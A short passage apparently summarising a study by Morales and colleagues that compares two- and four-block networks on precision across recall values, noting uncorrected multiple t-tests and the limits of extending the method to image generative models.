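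Morales and colleagues compared the networks with two and four blocks at 500 recall values, and the four-block network had significantly higher precision across 44.2% of the curve. They used a paired t-test at each value without correcting for the number of tests, and they recommend permutation or bootstrap methods for ensembles of this size. They call the experiments a proof of concept. For images, the score would depend on which network extracts the features, and the variation may differ between GANs, variational autoencoders and flows. Training a large image model 30 times would often take too much compute.
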